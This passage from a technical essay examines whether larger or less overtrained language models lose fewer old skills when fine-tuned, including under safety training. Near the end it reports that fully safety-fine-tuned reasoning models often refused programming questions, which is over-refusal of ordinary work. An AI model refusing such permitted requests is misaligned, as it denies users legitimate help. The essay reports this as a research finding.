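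The researchers trained each model on the second task at several learning rates and tracked its accuracy on both tasks, so they could compare models of different sizes at the same accuracy on the second task. Larger ResNets, an older type of image network, also forgot less than smaller ones. On a sequence of ten tasks, the largest transformer lost an average of only 1.8 percent accuracy per task.

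The benefit of size depended on pretraining. When the researchers trained ResNets from scratch on the same two tasks, larger ones did not clearly forget less. Pretrained ResNets also forgot less than untrained ones of the same size, even when the researchers stopped the pretrained models' training on the first task early so that both groups started the second task with the same accuracy.

This is a problem for premise 4. A network trained from scratch has learned only to sort pictures into five categories, so it should have far more spare capacity than one that has already learned 26,000, yet it forgot more. Longer pretraining should also use up capacity, but it reduced forgetting in every model tested. One could reply that pretrained features make the second task easy to learn, so that A, the capacity it requires, is small. That may well be right, but then the network's existing knowledge,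 rather than its spare capacity, protects the first task.

Ramasesh and colleagues suggest that pretraining and larger size reduce forgetting by separating the network's representations of different categories. Their measure of overlap is near 0 when the representations of two categories are at right angles. Overlap between categories from different tasks averaged 0.907 in a ResNet trained from scratch and 0.466 in a pretrained ResNet of the same size. Overlap and forgetting both fell with size in the pretrained models, and neither showed a clear trend in the models trained from scratch. This agrees with the theories in which width reduces interference between features, though it is only a correlation.

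The evidence from language models is more limited. In a preliminary test, Ramasesh and colleagues took models with 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters and trained them on film reviews, then on Wikipedia. The best joint performance on the two improved with size. Larger models predict both kinds of text better anyway, so this doesn't show that they forgot less.

### Points lost and shares lost

In most of these experiments, the network had learned the old skill during fine-tuning. An alignment tax usually concerns skills from pretraining, and the results for those are much worse. After fine-tuning on photographs of house numbers, ResNets of every size from 14 to 63 million parameters lost more than 99 percent of their accuracy on the original 26,000 categories.

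The vision transformers kept more of their accuracy on the original categories. The table gives this accuracy in percent, and the last two columns are calculated from it.

| Parameters | Before | After | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7M | 27.2 | 0.9 | 26.3 | 97% |
| 19.6M | 37.0 | 7.8 | 29.2 | 79% |
| 86.7M | 47.7 | 30.2 | 17.4 | 37% |

The 19.6M model forgot more than the 5.7M model when measured in accuracy points, but less as a share of its original accuracy. It lost 29.2 points and kept about a fifth of its accuracy, while the smaller model lost 26.3 points and kept only 3 percent. The smaller model started at 27.2 points, so it could not have lost as many points as the larger one did.

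The alignment tax is a difference in points, so a small model that scores barely above the bottom of the scale can't have a large tax, however thoroughly training wipes out its skill. This could partly explain why OpenAI's untuned 175B model had more to lose than the 1.3B model when there was no pretraining mix. It can't explain Bai and colleagues' result, because the small models had larger losses there.

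When the damage is milder, points lost and share lost show the same trend. After fine-tuning on the airplanes-to-trucks pictures instead of house numbers, the three transformers lost 8.6, 4.8 and 4.7 points, from smallest to largest, and the share lost also fell with size. The smallest ResNet lost 25.5 points, and the largest, more than four times its size, lost only slightly less, at 23.8.

Fine-tuning also gave the networks a new output layer. If the researchers tested the original categories with the old layer, a low score could mean that this layer no longer fits the changed features, even if the features still contain much of the information.

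### Language models that seemed to forget more

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, found the opposite trend. They used BLOOMZ, a family of multilingual models that already follow instructions, in sizes of 1.1B, 1.7B, 3B and 7.1B parameters. Each model learned five writing tasks in turn: simplifying text, replying with empathy, asking questions about a passage, explaining how sentences relate, and writing headlines. The researchers measured forgetting on general benchmarks as

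(score before − score after) / score before

averaged over the five stages. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, forgetting rose steadily with size, from 9.5 percent at 1.1B to 18.4 percent at 7.1B.

Later papers cite this study for opposite conclusions. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) correctly cites it as evidence that larger models forget more. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) lists it among the studies suggesting that forgetting diminishes with size.

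However, the MMLU scores are poor evidence that larger models are worse at retaining knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25 percent. The 1.1B model fell from 27.2 to 23.8, and the 7.1B model fell from 33.1 to 25.6. Both finished near chance, and the larger model fell further because it had started higher. Luo and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves.

The reading-comprehension scores are more informative because all four models finished above chance, which is again 25% because the questions have four options. The last column of the table gives the points each model lost as a share of its initial margin above chance.

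| Size | Before | After | Points lost | Share of lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 36.8 | 27.3 | 9.5 | 81% |
| 1.7B | 42.7 | 30.1 | 12.6 | 71% |
| 3B | 48.3 | 31.4 | 16.9 | 73% |
| 7.1B | 48.8 | 33.1 | 15.7 | 66% |

The 7.1B model forgot far more than the 1.1B model, both in points and on the measure that Luo and colleagues used. Relative to guessing, it forgot somewhat less. This last measure seems the most sensible here, since guessing takes no skill. On that measure, the study weakly supports the idea that larger models retain more.

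This evidence is weak partly because the researchers used only one order of tasks, and partly because they trained the smallest models on four processors instead of eight, with the same number of examples per processor. Unless they adjusted for this, the smallest models trained on batches half the size and took twice as many steps, which may have made them forget more.

### Equal steps or equal results

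A larger model usually learns more from the same number of training steps. If it also forgets more, that could be because it has learned more of the new task, and models of different sizes might forget equally when compared at the same performance on that task.

Kalajdzievski's experiment illustrates this within a single model, Meta's Llama 2 7B chat. Kalajdzievski froze the model and trained LoRA adapters of six sizes, the largest with 32 times as many parameters as the smallest. The training data was either a set of instructions with answers or 100 recent news articles. Kalajdzievski measured forgetting as how far the fine-tuned model's predictions on Wikipedia text had moved from those of the original model.

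After the same number of fine-tuning steps, larger adapters had caused more forgetting but had also learned the new data better. At the same loss on the new data, adapters of different sizes caused about the same amount of forgetting. Forgetting was close to linear in that loss (R² = 0.945 for the instructions and 0.974 for the news).

This result doesn't show whether forgetting depends on model size, so it is no evidence for or against premise 4. Kalajdzievski used the same 7B model throughout, and the "number of parameters" in the scaling law is the number that training adjusts. Kalajdzievski chose this design because models of different sizes often differ in their pretraining too, which would confound the comparison. The experiment does show that the same training runs can be read as evidence either that forgetting grows with the number of trained parameters or that the two are unrelated.

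Unequal progress on the new tasks probably does not explain the results for BLOOMZ, at least between the two largest sizes. After training, the 3B and 7.1B models scored nearly the same on all five writing tasks, including 59.7 each on question writing.

Kalajdzievski also found that many of a model's answers can change with little effect on its benchmark score. After instruction training, the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice reasoning test fell only from 54.1 to 52.0 percent, but it gave a different answer from the original model on about a third of the questions. Some answers may have become worse while others became better. If this had been alignment training, the tax would be 2.1 points. A tax near zero therefore doesn't show that training left the old skill untouched, as premise 4 requires.

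Shenfeld and colleagues compared model sizes at equal success on the new task. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 3B, 7B and 14B parameters on chemistry questions with written answers, trying many combinations of learning rate, batch size and training length. For each size, they plotted the best average score on older benchmarks against accuracy in chemistry. These benchmarks covered commonsense reasoning, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. Larger models started with higher scores on them, but the trade-off was the same. At every size, high accuracy in chemistry required a substantial loss on the older benchmarks.

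Of these experiments, this one is the closest to measuring an alignment tax, because it tests broad skills that the models had before fine-tuning. Its result counts against premise 4, since the 14B model should have had more spare capacity than the 3B model. But the experiment covers only one new task and less than a fivefold range of model sizes, while the vision transformers of Ramasesh and colleagues covered a fifteenfold range. It also does not show whether a 14B model is large enough to have spare capacity.

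The two studies may also disagree because the old skills they tested were not equally similar to the new task. In the main experiments on images, the old and new tasks were nearly alike, and pretraining had prepared the network for both. The chemistry training had much less in common with the old skills, programming and commonsense reasoning. The house-number results suggest that similarity matters, because the damage was severe when the new task was unlike the pretraining data.

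### Width without pretraining

Some experiments vary only width, which makes the effect of extra capacity easier to see. In *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021) trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits, first upright and then rotated by 22.5, 45, 67.5 and 90 degrees. They measured forgetting as the drop from a task's highest accuracy to its final accuracy. Widening the network from 32 to 2,048 neurons per layer reduced average forgetting from 36.9 to 26.7 percentage points. Adding layers also adds parameters, but it did not reduce forgetting.

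The wider networks learned each new rotation slightly better than the narrow ones did, so slower learning does not explain why they forgot less. Without replay, they did about as well as the narrowest network did when it practiced on 125 or 250 stored old examples.

The most useful figures for premise 4 come from networks that learned all five rotations at once. The narrowest network reached an average accuracy of 91.2 percent this way, so it had enough capacity for all five, but it ended at 65.9 percent when it learned them one after another. The widest network reached 94.0 percent when it learned the rotations together and 75.2 percent when it learned them one after another. Making the network 64 times as wide therefore reduced the gap between the two ways of training from about 25 points to almost 19.

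Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that capacity alone can't explain forgetting, and they support this with a small proof. One-layer and two-layer linear networks can represent exactly the same functions if the two-layer network's hidden layer is wide enough, so in that sense they have the same capacity. The researchers construct two tasks where learning the second doesn't harm performance on the first in the one-layer network, but can harm it in the two-layer network. The difference comes from the path that gradient descent takes.

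However, *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), an earlier paper by Ramasesh with other colleagues, found that varying the width of three types of image network barely changed the percentage drop in accuracy on the first task. The length of training may partly explain the difference, since those networks trained until they fitted their training data perfectly, while Mirzadeh and colleagues stopped after five passes through the data. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that training networks to high accuracy increases average forgetting, because accuracy on each task then reaches a higher peak and can drop further.

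The same paper looked for lazy training in wide networks and found that the parameters changed a lot relative to their starting values, even at widths beyond those used in practice. In Graldi and colleagues' experiments, width reduced forgetting only under lazy training, so extra width may not protect ordinary networks much.

### Does new learning go where there is room?

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, provide some evidence that, at least in small image networks, new learning goes into unused parts of the network, as premise 4 requires. They trained networks first on pictures with random labels, then mostly on correctly labeled pictures, and identified the neurons that responded most strongly at the end of each phase. The two sets of neurons overlapped considerably in narrow networks, and the overlap generally fell as the networks became wider.

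The main question in that study was how early training affects later learning, which is the reverse of forgetting. Narrow networks trained first on random labels were later less accurate on the correctly labeled pictures than narrow networks trained on correct labels from the start. In wide networks this difference almost disappeared. The narrow networks were large enough for the task, since they learned the correct labels well when trained on them first.

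By the end, accuracy on the original random labels was low at every network size, even though the wide networks had used largely different neurons for the later task. This was a harsh test, because a quarter of the later training used new random labels, which may have overwritten the old ones directly. But it shows that a network can learn a new task largely with different neurons and still forget the old one.

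Harwani and Zheng also trained language models with about 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. Some spent the first half of training on English, and others on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, all of them trained on a mixture that was three-quarters English. At every size, the models that had not started on English ended up worse at English than those that had. The larger models were trained on more data, so they did not necessarily have more spare capacity relative to what they had to learn.

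The language results are also hard to interpret because English made up 87.5 percent of all training for the models that started with it, and only 37.5 percent for the others. Harwani and Zheng think that each phase was long enough for learning to level off, but some of the difference may come from the others having seen less English.

### The same network can keep a skill or lose it

The clearest way to test whether capacity is enough is to keep the network the same and vary how it learns the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues did this with a small network that had learned to classify digits and items of clothing. They then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones. When shown an even digit, the network could name any even digit and be marked correct, so it could get every answer right in many different ways.

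The network lost much of its ability to recognize clothing when the training labels were an arbitrary choice among the correct answers, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. It lost much less when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to what it already tended to answer. The network was the same size and learned the same new skill in both cases.

In this experiment, the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned networks, measured on the new task, closely predicted forgetting (R² = 0.96). The size of the parameter change was a much weaker predictor (R² between 0.34 and 0.58).

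The same group found a similar contrast in the 3B Qwen model. Supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools reduced the model's scores on older benchmarks. Reinforcement learning reached similar accuracy on the new tasks but left the older scores nearly unchanged, even without a KL penalty. So the 3B model had enough capacity to learn these tasks without losing its old skills, but it still lost some of them under supervised fine-tuning. KL divergence predicted forgetting here too, though less closely (R² = 0.71).

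Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to where the training text comes from. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it wrote itself, so each update only shifts probability among answers it was already fairly likely to write. Supervised fine-tuning can pull the model toward answers it would hardly ever have given. But reinforcement learning does not always protect old skills. Without the pretraining mix, OpenAI's models got worse at reading comprehension during RLHF at all three sizes.

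These results do not rule out a role for capacity. The researchers do not know why a larger KL divergence goes with more forgetting, and they mention limited capacity as one possible reason. They measured the relationship only in a toy network, a 3B language model and a robot-control model, so it is unknown whether a larger language model would forget less at the same divergence.

A model's earlier training can affect forgetting as much as how it learns the new task. Luo and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B and Alpaca-7B on their five writing tasks. Alpaca is LLaMA-7B after further training on 52,000 instructions, so it has the same number of parameters and, if anything, slightly less spare capacity. Forgetting on reading comprehension was 31.7 percent in LLaMA and 10.3 percent in Alpaca. Forgetting differed more between these two models than between the 1.1B and 7.1B BLOOMZ models on all three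 groups of benchmarks.

Mixing in 10,000 of the general instructions during the later training also reduced forgetting. On the humanities part of MMLU, LLaMA-7B's score fell from 34.7 to 26.8 percent without them and to 30 percent with them. This fits what Marek and colleagues found with replay. Mixing in earlier data again changes how much a model keeps without changing its capacity.

Premise 4 is therefore too strong as worded. Spare capacity makes it possible for a network to learn something new without losing an old skill, but it does not ensure that training will have that result.

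## Small models trained on very large amounts of text

A lack of spare capacity could be one reason small networks lose old skills, even though having it doesn't guarantee that a network keeps them. The best place to look for such a shortage is in small models trained on enormous amounts of text. If premise 1 is right, pretraining should have used up these models' capacity, and if premise 3 is also right, they should be unable to learn something new without losing something old.

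Small models trained on very large amounts of text forget more. However, long pretraining also makes a network fragile, so that almost any change to its parameters damages it. A fragile network's behavior is hard to distinguish from that of a network with no spare capacity.

### Why developers overtrain small models

With a fixed amount of computation for training, a developer can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Training on about 20 tokens of text per parameter is usually estimated to give the best predictions for that amount of computation. This estimate leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers often "overtrain" them, which means training them on far more than 20 tokens per parameter despite the extra training cost.

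*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from Meta. Llama-2-7B was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens, 13 times the recommended amount, and Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion, about 1,900 tokens per parameter. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) puts recent production systems at hundreds to thousands of tokens per parameter. Marek and colleagues give the highest figure, an upper end of 60,000, citing the technical report on the Qwen3 models. At that ratio, a model with 600 million parameters would have been trained on 36 trillion tokens.

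How full a network is depends on how much of the text it has stored by the time training stops, so a high ratio of tokens to parameters doesn't by itself show that it is full. Even at a low estimate of one bit per token, 20 tokens per parameter contain about 20 bits for each parameter, several times what a parameter can store. But Allen-Zhu and Li's networks stored less when they saw each fact fewer times, so short pretraining probably leaves some capacity unused.

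### Better before fine-tuning, worse after it

Springer and colleagues studied OLMo-1B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints saved during pretraining. They fine-tuned these checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, the helpfulness and harmlessness data of Bai and colleagues, using ordinary instruction tuning without reinforcement learning. For each checkpoint, they chose the learning rate that gave the best result on the fine-tuning task.

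Before fine-tuning, later checkpoints did better on every test. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did about 3 percent worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2 percent worse on ARC, a set of science questions. It performed at the level of a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues use the term "catastrophic overtraining" for cases like this, where more pretraining makes the fine-tuned model worse.

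The result depended partly on the new task. When the same checkpoints were fine-tuned to answer questions about images, scores on that task kept rising with longer pretraining, while scores on a test of physical common sense fell.

The decline seen in the 1B model did not appear in a 7B model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The larger model may have been protected by its size, or it may not have been overtrained enough. For a 7B model, 3 trillion tokens are only about 430 per parameter, while the decline in the 1B model began at around 2,500 per parameter. A 7B model would need about 17.5 trillion tokens to reach that ratio.

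The same ambiguity could affect the alignment tax. If a developer pretrains every size of a model family on the same text, the smallest model is also the most overtrained. With 400 billion tokens, for example, a 13M model would get about 31,000 tokens per parameter and a 52B model fewer than 8. If the tax falls with size in such a family, the cause could be the amount of text per parameter, and a small model pretrained on less text might have a much smaller tax.

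Another problem with the OLMo comparison is that the developers lowered the learning rate during pretraining, so the checkpoints differ in learning rate as well as in the amount of text. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then changed the finished models, either by adding random noise to the parameters or by fine-tuning them on tasks such as mathematics and code.

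For noise of a given size, and for fine-tuning at a given learning rate, the damage to the model's predictions on web text grew with the length of pretraining. At first the base model improved faster than the damage grew, so longer pretraining still led to better predictions after the noise or fine-tuning. Beyond some point the damage grew faster. Even with the best learning rate chosen for each new task, the 30M model's predictions on web text eventually got worse with longer pretraining for four of the six tasks.

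Noise contains nothing to learn, so the noise experiment shows that longer pretraining makes a network easier to damage even when no new skill competes for its capacity. A lack of spare capacity could still be the underlying cause. If a network stores more information in each parameter, each parameter presumably has to be more exact, so growing sensitivity may be a sign that the network is filling up.

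### Sensitivity in a linear network

Springer and colleagues also show mathematically how sensitivity can grow. Their model is a two-layer linear network that learns a task with d features of different strengths. Training picks up the features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the error by σ², but it also creates something for noise to disturb. If someone then adds noise of variance γ² to every parameter, the error after the noise has changed by at least

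(2dγ² − σ) × σ

because of that feature. Suppose d is 100 and γ is 0.05, so that 2dγ² is 0.5. A feature of strength 2 reduces the error by 4 and exposes the network to 1 unit of noise damage, which is a good bargain. A feature of strength 0.2 reduces the error by 0.04 and adds 0.10 of damage. Since the weak features come last, continued pretraining eventually makes the disturbed network worse.

Fine-tuning works similarly. The new task has the same features at different strengths, and fine-tuning moves each feature the network has learned from its old strength to the new one. Features that the network never learned stay at zero. For each learned feature, the error on the old task rises by about

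(new strength − old strength)²

If the old strength is 0.2 and the new one is 0.5, the rise is 0.09, more than the 0.04 the network gained by learning the feature. With less pretraining, the network would have ended up better at the old task.

This network has enough capacity for every feature of the pretraining task but still becomes more sensitive, so overtraining can do harm without any shortage of capacity. The fine-tuning half of the argument is more limited, because the two tasks require different outputs for the same inputs, and one network could not produce both at any capacity. Penalizing movement away from the pretrained network delays the damage in this model, but the network then learns the new task less well.

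### A network that cannot hold both languages

The best evidence for real fullness comes from Marek and colleagues. They pretrained a network with 6 million parameters mostly on English in two versions, one with 20 tokens per parameter and one with 17,000, or about 100 billion tokens in total. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish while penalizing any change in the network's predictions on text it had generated itself:

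total loss = loss on Spanish + λ × KL divergence from the pretrained network

The network trained on 20 tokens per parameter got better at Spanish without getting worse at English. The overtrained network could get better at one language only by getting worse at the other, and the value of λ determined how much it lost in each.

In a related experiment, the researchers set a target loss on Spanish and varied λ. With a weak penalty, every network reached the target but forgot a lot of English. A stronger penalty reduced the forgetting, but the small and overtrained networks then failed to reach the target within 100 passes through the data.

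This is better evidence of a shortage than the OLMo result. The KL penalty pushes the network to repair accidental damage to English, so a trade-off that remains despite it is more likely to be a real limit. Marek and colleagues also trained a small network on mixtures of English and Spanish until it stopped improving, and no mixture gave a low loss on both languages. The order of training can't explain that, since the network learned the two languages together. Premises 1 and 3 both look right for a network this small.

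Forgetting here is measured relative to where each network started. The network trained on 20 tokens per parameter was worse at English to begin with, so it had less English ability to lose.

The researchers also pretrained networks of several sizes until all had the same loss, then fine-tuned them to the same loss on Spanish. The larger networks forgot less, which fits the hypothesis. But a larger network needs less text to reach a given loss, so the larger networks were also less overtrained. The comparison can't separate the benefit of more parameters from that of shorter pretraining.

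When they repeated the test with educational web text followed by mathematics, they expressed forgetting as wasted pretraining. A value of 90 percent means the fine-tuned network predicts the old text as well as a network pretrained on 10 percent fewer tokens. At equal pretraining loss, larger networks again forgot less, with or without replay. But replay reduced forgetting much more than larger size did, and with λ set to 10 it removed most of the forgetting across the sizes they tested.

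Most of these networks had 46 million parameters or fewer. The only one with at least a billion is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a finished Meta model, which Marek and colleagues fine-tuned on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its scores on tests of science and general knowledge, and the KL penalty on self-generated text almost completely prevented this. So the 1B model had enough spare capacity to learn an unfamiliar programming language. None of the experiments used preference or safety data, and the researchers inferred how much spare capacity the networks had from their size and loss.

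### Equal loss, unequal forgetting

Marek and colleagues pretrained 6M-parameter networks at different learning rates until each reached the same loss on English, then fine-tuned them to the same loss on Spanish. The networks pretrained at higher learning rates forgot less, both with and without replay. If fullness were the whole explanation, the networks should have forgotten roughly the same amount, because they were the same size and predicted their pretraining text equally well.

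A likely reason is sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises when the parameters move away from where pretraining left them. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use a standard approximation for small changes:

forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature in the direction of movement

Forgetting here means the increase in loss on pretraining text. Quadrupling the curvature of that loss increases forgetting as much as moving the parameters twice as far.

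They reduced sharpness with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each training step, SAM moves the parameters a short way in the direction that makes the loss worse, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original parameters. This favors parameter settings that still work well after small changes. They compared SAM with AdamW, the standard training method, in networks with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters.

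A 60M-parameter network was pretrained on 192 billion tokens, or 3,200 per parameter, and then fine-tuned on code. Its loss on the pretraining text rose by 0.5 when it had been pretrained with AdamW but only by 0.1 with SAM, for the same loss on code. On three of the five fine-tuning datasets, the AdamW networks began to forget more once pretraining had lowered their loss far enough, while the SAM networks did not. SAM also reduced forgetting when the base networks had equal losses on pretraining text, so networks that learn their pretraining text equally well can differ greatly in how much they forget.

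At 800 tokens per parameter, SAM's advantage was larger for models with 60M and 150M parameters than for those with 20M. This is some evidence that greater size alone does not make models less fragile, though only over a narrow range of very small models.

Watts and colleagues then took OLMo-2-1B after 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion, using either SAM or the usual method. The SAM version started out slightly worse, with an average benchmark score of 42.9 against 43.2. But its scores fell 31 and 22 percent less than the other version's after fine-tuning on two mathematics datasets, and 35 percent less after fine-tuning on instructions. The paper is inconsistent about a fourth dataset, on music, reporting better robustness in one place and no improvement in another. When the researchers cut each parameter to 4 bits, the SAM version lost 40 percent less performance. Like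 noise, this kind of compression gives the model nothing new to learn, so competition for capacity can't explain the benefit.

A defender of the hypothesis could reply that a flat network is less full. If its parameters can be imprecise without harm, the network takes fewer bits to describe, and the unused precision is a sort of spare capacity. That reading seems fair, but it changes premise 1. The capacity that pretraining uses would then depend on the training method as well as on the network's size and the amount of text, and a developer could free some of it without adding parameters.

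### Learning rate or amount of text

Developers normally lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining because this improves the base model. Yano and colleagues tested whether lowering it also makes the model harder to fine-tune. They pretrained 1B and 8B models with various learning rate schedules and fine-tuned them on a large set of instructions. The table compares the average benchmark scores, in points, of the models whose learning rate stayed constant with the best scores from any schedule that lowered it.

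| Model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens and a second stage of 500 billion | −0.3 | +1.4 |

In every case, models trained with a constant learning rate did worse before fine-tuning, and better after it, than models whose rate was lowered. Lowering the rate also made the 1B model two to three times as sharp, and sharper models generally did worse after fine-tuning (r = −0.709, from only a handful of schedules).

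These differences are small and do not measure forgetting directly. Yano and colleagues used different benchmarks before and after fine-tuning, so a higher score afterwards may mean that the model learned the instructions better rather than that it kept more of its old skills.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, go further and attribute overtraining largely to the falling learning rate. They consider the capacity explanation, that a network which fits its pretraining text better has to sacrifice more of that fit to learn anything else, but think it is incomplete. When they fine-tuned four 1B models on Anthropic-HH, larger steps harmed general skills more, even though network size and loss on the fine-tuning data were the same and only the path that fine-tuning took was different.

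Their most interesting case is SmolLM3, a 3B model whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. Sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase, even as the model trained on more text. When the learning rate fell, sharpness rose and forgetting after fine-tuning suddenly increased. If the model had been slowly running out of spare capacity, forgetting should have increased gradually throughout pretraining.

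This is strong evidence against a simple link between the amount of text and forgetting, but it comes from one training run, and Rofin and colleagues say they cannot claim causality. A model's predictions also improve when its learning rate falls, so it may be storing more at that moment. The comparisons at equal loss by Marek and colleagues and Watts and colleagues address that objection better.

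The learning rate can't be the whole explanation either. Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all their own runs, and the networks trained on more text were still more fragile. Perhaps this is because longer runs have more steps at low learning rates, and their experiment doesn't let us separate that from an effect of the text itself.

### The same checkpoint with a gentler start

Another way to tell a full network from a fragile one is to leave the pretrained network alone and change how fine-tuning begins. If the network is full, a gentler start shouldn't create room. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, did this with the OLMo-1B checkpoints that had shown catastrophic overtraining. They switched gradually from the old objective to the new one:

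loss = (1 − α) × loss on pretraining text + α × loss on instructions

The weight α starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1, after which the model trains only on the instructions.

With an abrupt switch, checkpoints with more pretraining did worse after fine-tuning on both Anthropic-HH and another instruction dataset, Tulu-v1. This reproduced the earlier result. With the gradual switch, performance held steady or increased with longer pretraining, and the final checkpoint gave the best result of all on Tulu-v1. Replaying pretraining text throughout fine-tuning also helped.

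This result is strong evidence against a lack of spare capacity as the cause of the decline in OLMo-1B. The final checkpoint has the same number of parameters and the same stored knowledge whichever way fine-tuning begins, so if it had too little spare capacity to learn to follow instructions, the gradual switch should have failed too. The experiment measures how performance after fine-tuning changes with the length of pretraining, so it doesn't show that the alignment tax disappeared. A model that benefits from longer pretraining can still lose some skill when it learns to follow instructions. The experiment also covers only one model size.

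Fragility therefore seems to be the better explanation at 1 billion parameters, and fullness at 6 million. There may be no sharp boundary between the two explanations, because a nearly full network would also be fragile, and replay can repair accidental damage only as far as the network has spare capacity.

### From Spanish to human preferences

Spanish is a lot for a 6M-parameter network to learn, but a hundred thousand preference labels would take up less than 1 percent of its storage. A network without enough spare capacity to learn Spanish might therefore still have room for the labels. It is therefore risky to extend the result of Marek and colleagues to RLHF, even for models as small as the smallest that Bai and colleagues trained.

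The fragility explanation doesn't have this problem, because a short round of preference training could badly harm a fragile model while teaching it very little. If small models are usually the most overtrained in their families, they could also be the most fragile. The alignment tax would then fall with size even if every model in the family had spare capacity.

That remains a conjecture, because Watts and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning and compression and list reinforcement learning and preference training as open questions. Reinforcement learning may also change a model less than supervised fine-tuning does, as Shenfeld and colleagues found when they measured KL divergence. If so, even a fragile model might keep most of its skills.

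## How much of the network alignment training needs

If preference training can badly harm a fragile model while teaching it very little, the alignment objective may need hardly any capacity, which would greatly weaken premise 2. Researchers can test this by limiting the changes safety training can make. If the training still works when confined to a tiny part of the network and the model keeps its old skills, then A, the capacity the objective requires, is small, and the tax under ordinary training needs another explanation.

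### Safety updates of rank one

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices, each of which turns one vector into another. The added parameters in a LoRA adapter form a correction to such a matrix W, built from two thin matrices:

new matrix = W + s × B × A

Here s is a fixed scale, and the rank is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million parameters. At rank 1, B and A each have 4,096 numbers, so training adjusts 8,192 numbers, 0.05 percent as many as W has. At rank 8 it adjusts 65,536, or 0.4 percent.

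A rank-1 correction can only add one fixed vector, set by B, to the output in proportion to how far the input points in one direction, set by A. In safety training, the direction might represent "this request is harmful" and the vector might push the model toward refusing.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested whether low-rank adapters are enough for safety training. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had reported in *Safety Tax* that models trained to reason step by step reason less well after safety training. Xue and Mirzasoleiman fine-tuned three such models, with 7B, 8B and 14B parameters, on harmful questions paired with refusals. Full fine-tuning made the models safer but worse at competition mathematics, science questions and programming. Rank-1 adapters made them about as safe and kept their scores close to the original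 ones. Higher ranks brought no clear benefit.

In the 14B model, adapting a single matrix in each of 16 middle layers out of 48 was often enough. If each matrix is about 5,000 by 14,000, the adapters have about 304,000 parameters in total, or 0.002 percent of the model.

Full fine-tuning changes much more than this. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured the stable rank of its updates, which is roughly the number of directions in which a matrix changes substantially. The stable rank was between about 40 and 100 in most layers of the 14B model. They suspect that the unnecessary changes cause the damage to reasoning.

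Some of the damage may be refusal rather than lost reasoning. They mention that the fully fine-tuned models often refused to answer programming questions, and that an earlier test had hidden this by supplying the opening of each answer. A model that refuses to write a program may still know how, so this part of the tax looks like suppression rather than displacement.

### Why a low rank might help, and when it does not

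Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain their result with a linear model that learns an old task and then a new one. The two tasks use separate directions of the input, so one matrix can do both almost perfectly. Full fine-tuning still destroys performance on the old task, because the new data contains only weak noise in the old task's directions, and the best way to handle noise is to set its weights to zero. If training runs to the end, the model's error on the old task is at least as large as if it always predicted zero.

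An adapter has only as many directions as its rank, and in this model it uses them for the new task first. If it has more than it needs, it uses the surplus to erase the strongest parts of the old task. The damage is at most about

surplus rank / intrinsic dimension of the old task

as a share of the error from always predicting zero. The intrinsic dimension is the stable rank of the old task's own matrix. With a surplus of 3, the limit is about 2.5 percent for an old task of dimension 118, and 20 percent for one of dimension 15. So a network can have room for both tasks and lose one of them anyway, which is another argument against premise 4. Real fine-tuning usually stops long before it reaches this end point, though, so the full loss in the theory is a worst case.

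The theory implies that low-rank training should protect simple skills less well than complex ones. The researchers tested this by giving safety training to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which follows instructions but has no special training in reasoning. LoRA no longer gave a good compromise between safety and other skills. They think this is because following instructions is a simpler skill than reasoning. But this was also by far the smallest model they tested, so the spare-capacity hypothesis predicts the same failure. Testing a 1.5B reasoning model, or a 14B model without reasoning training, would help separate the two explanations.

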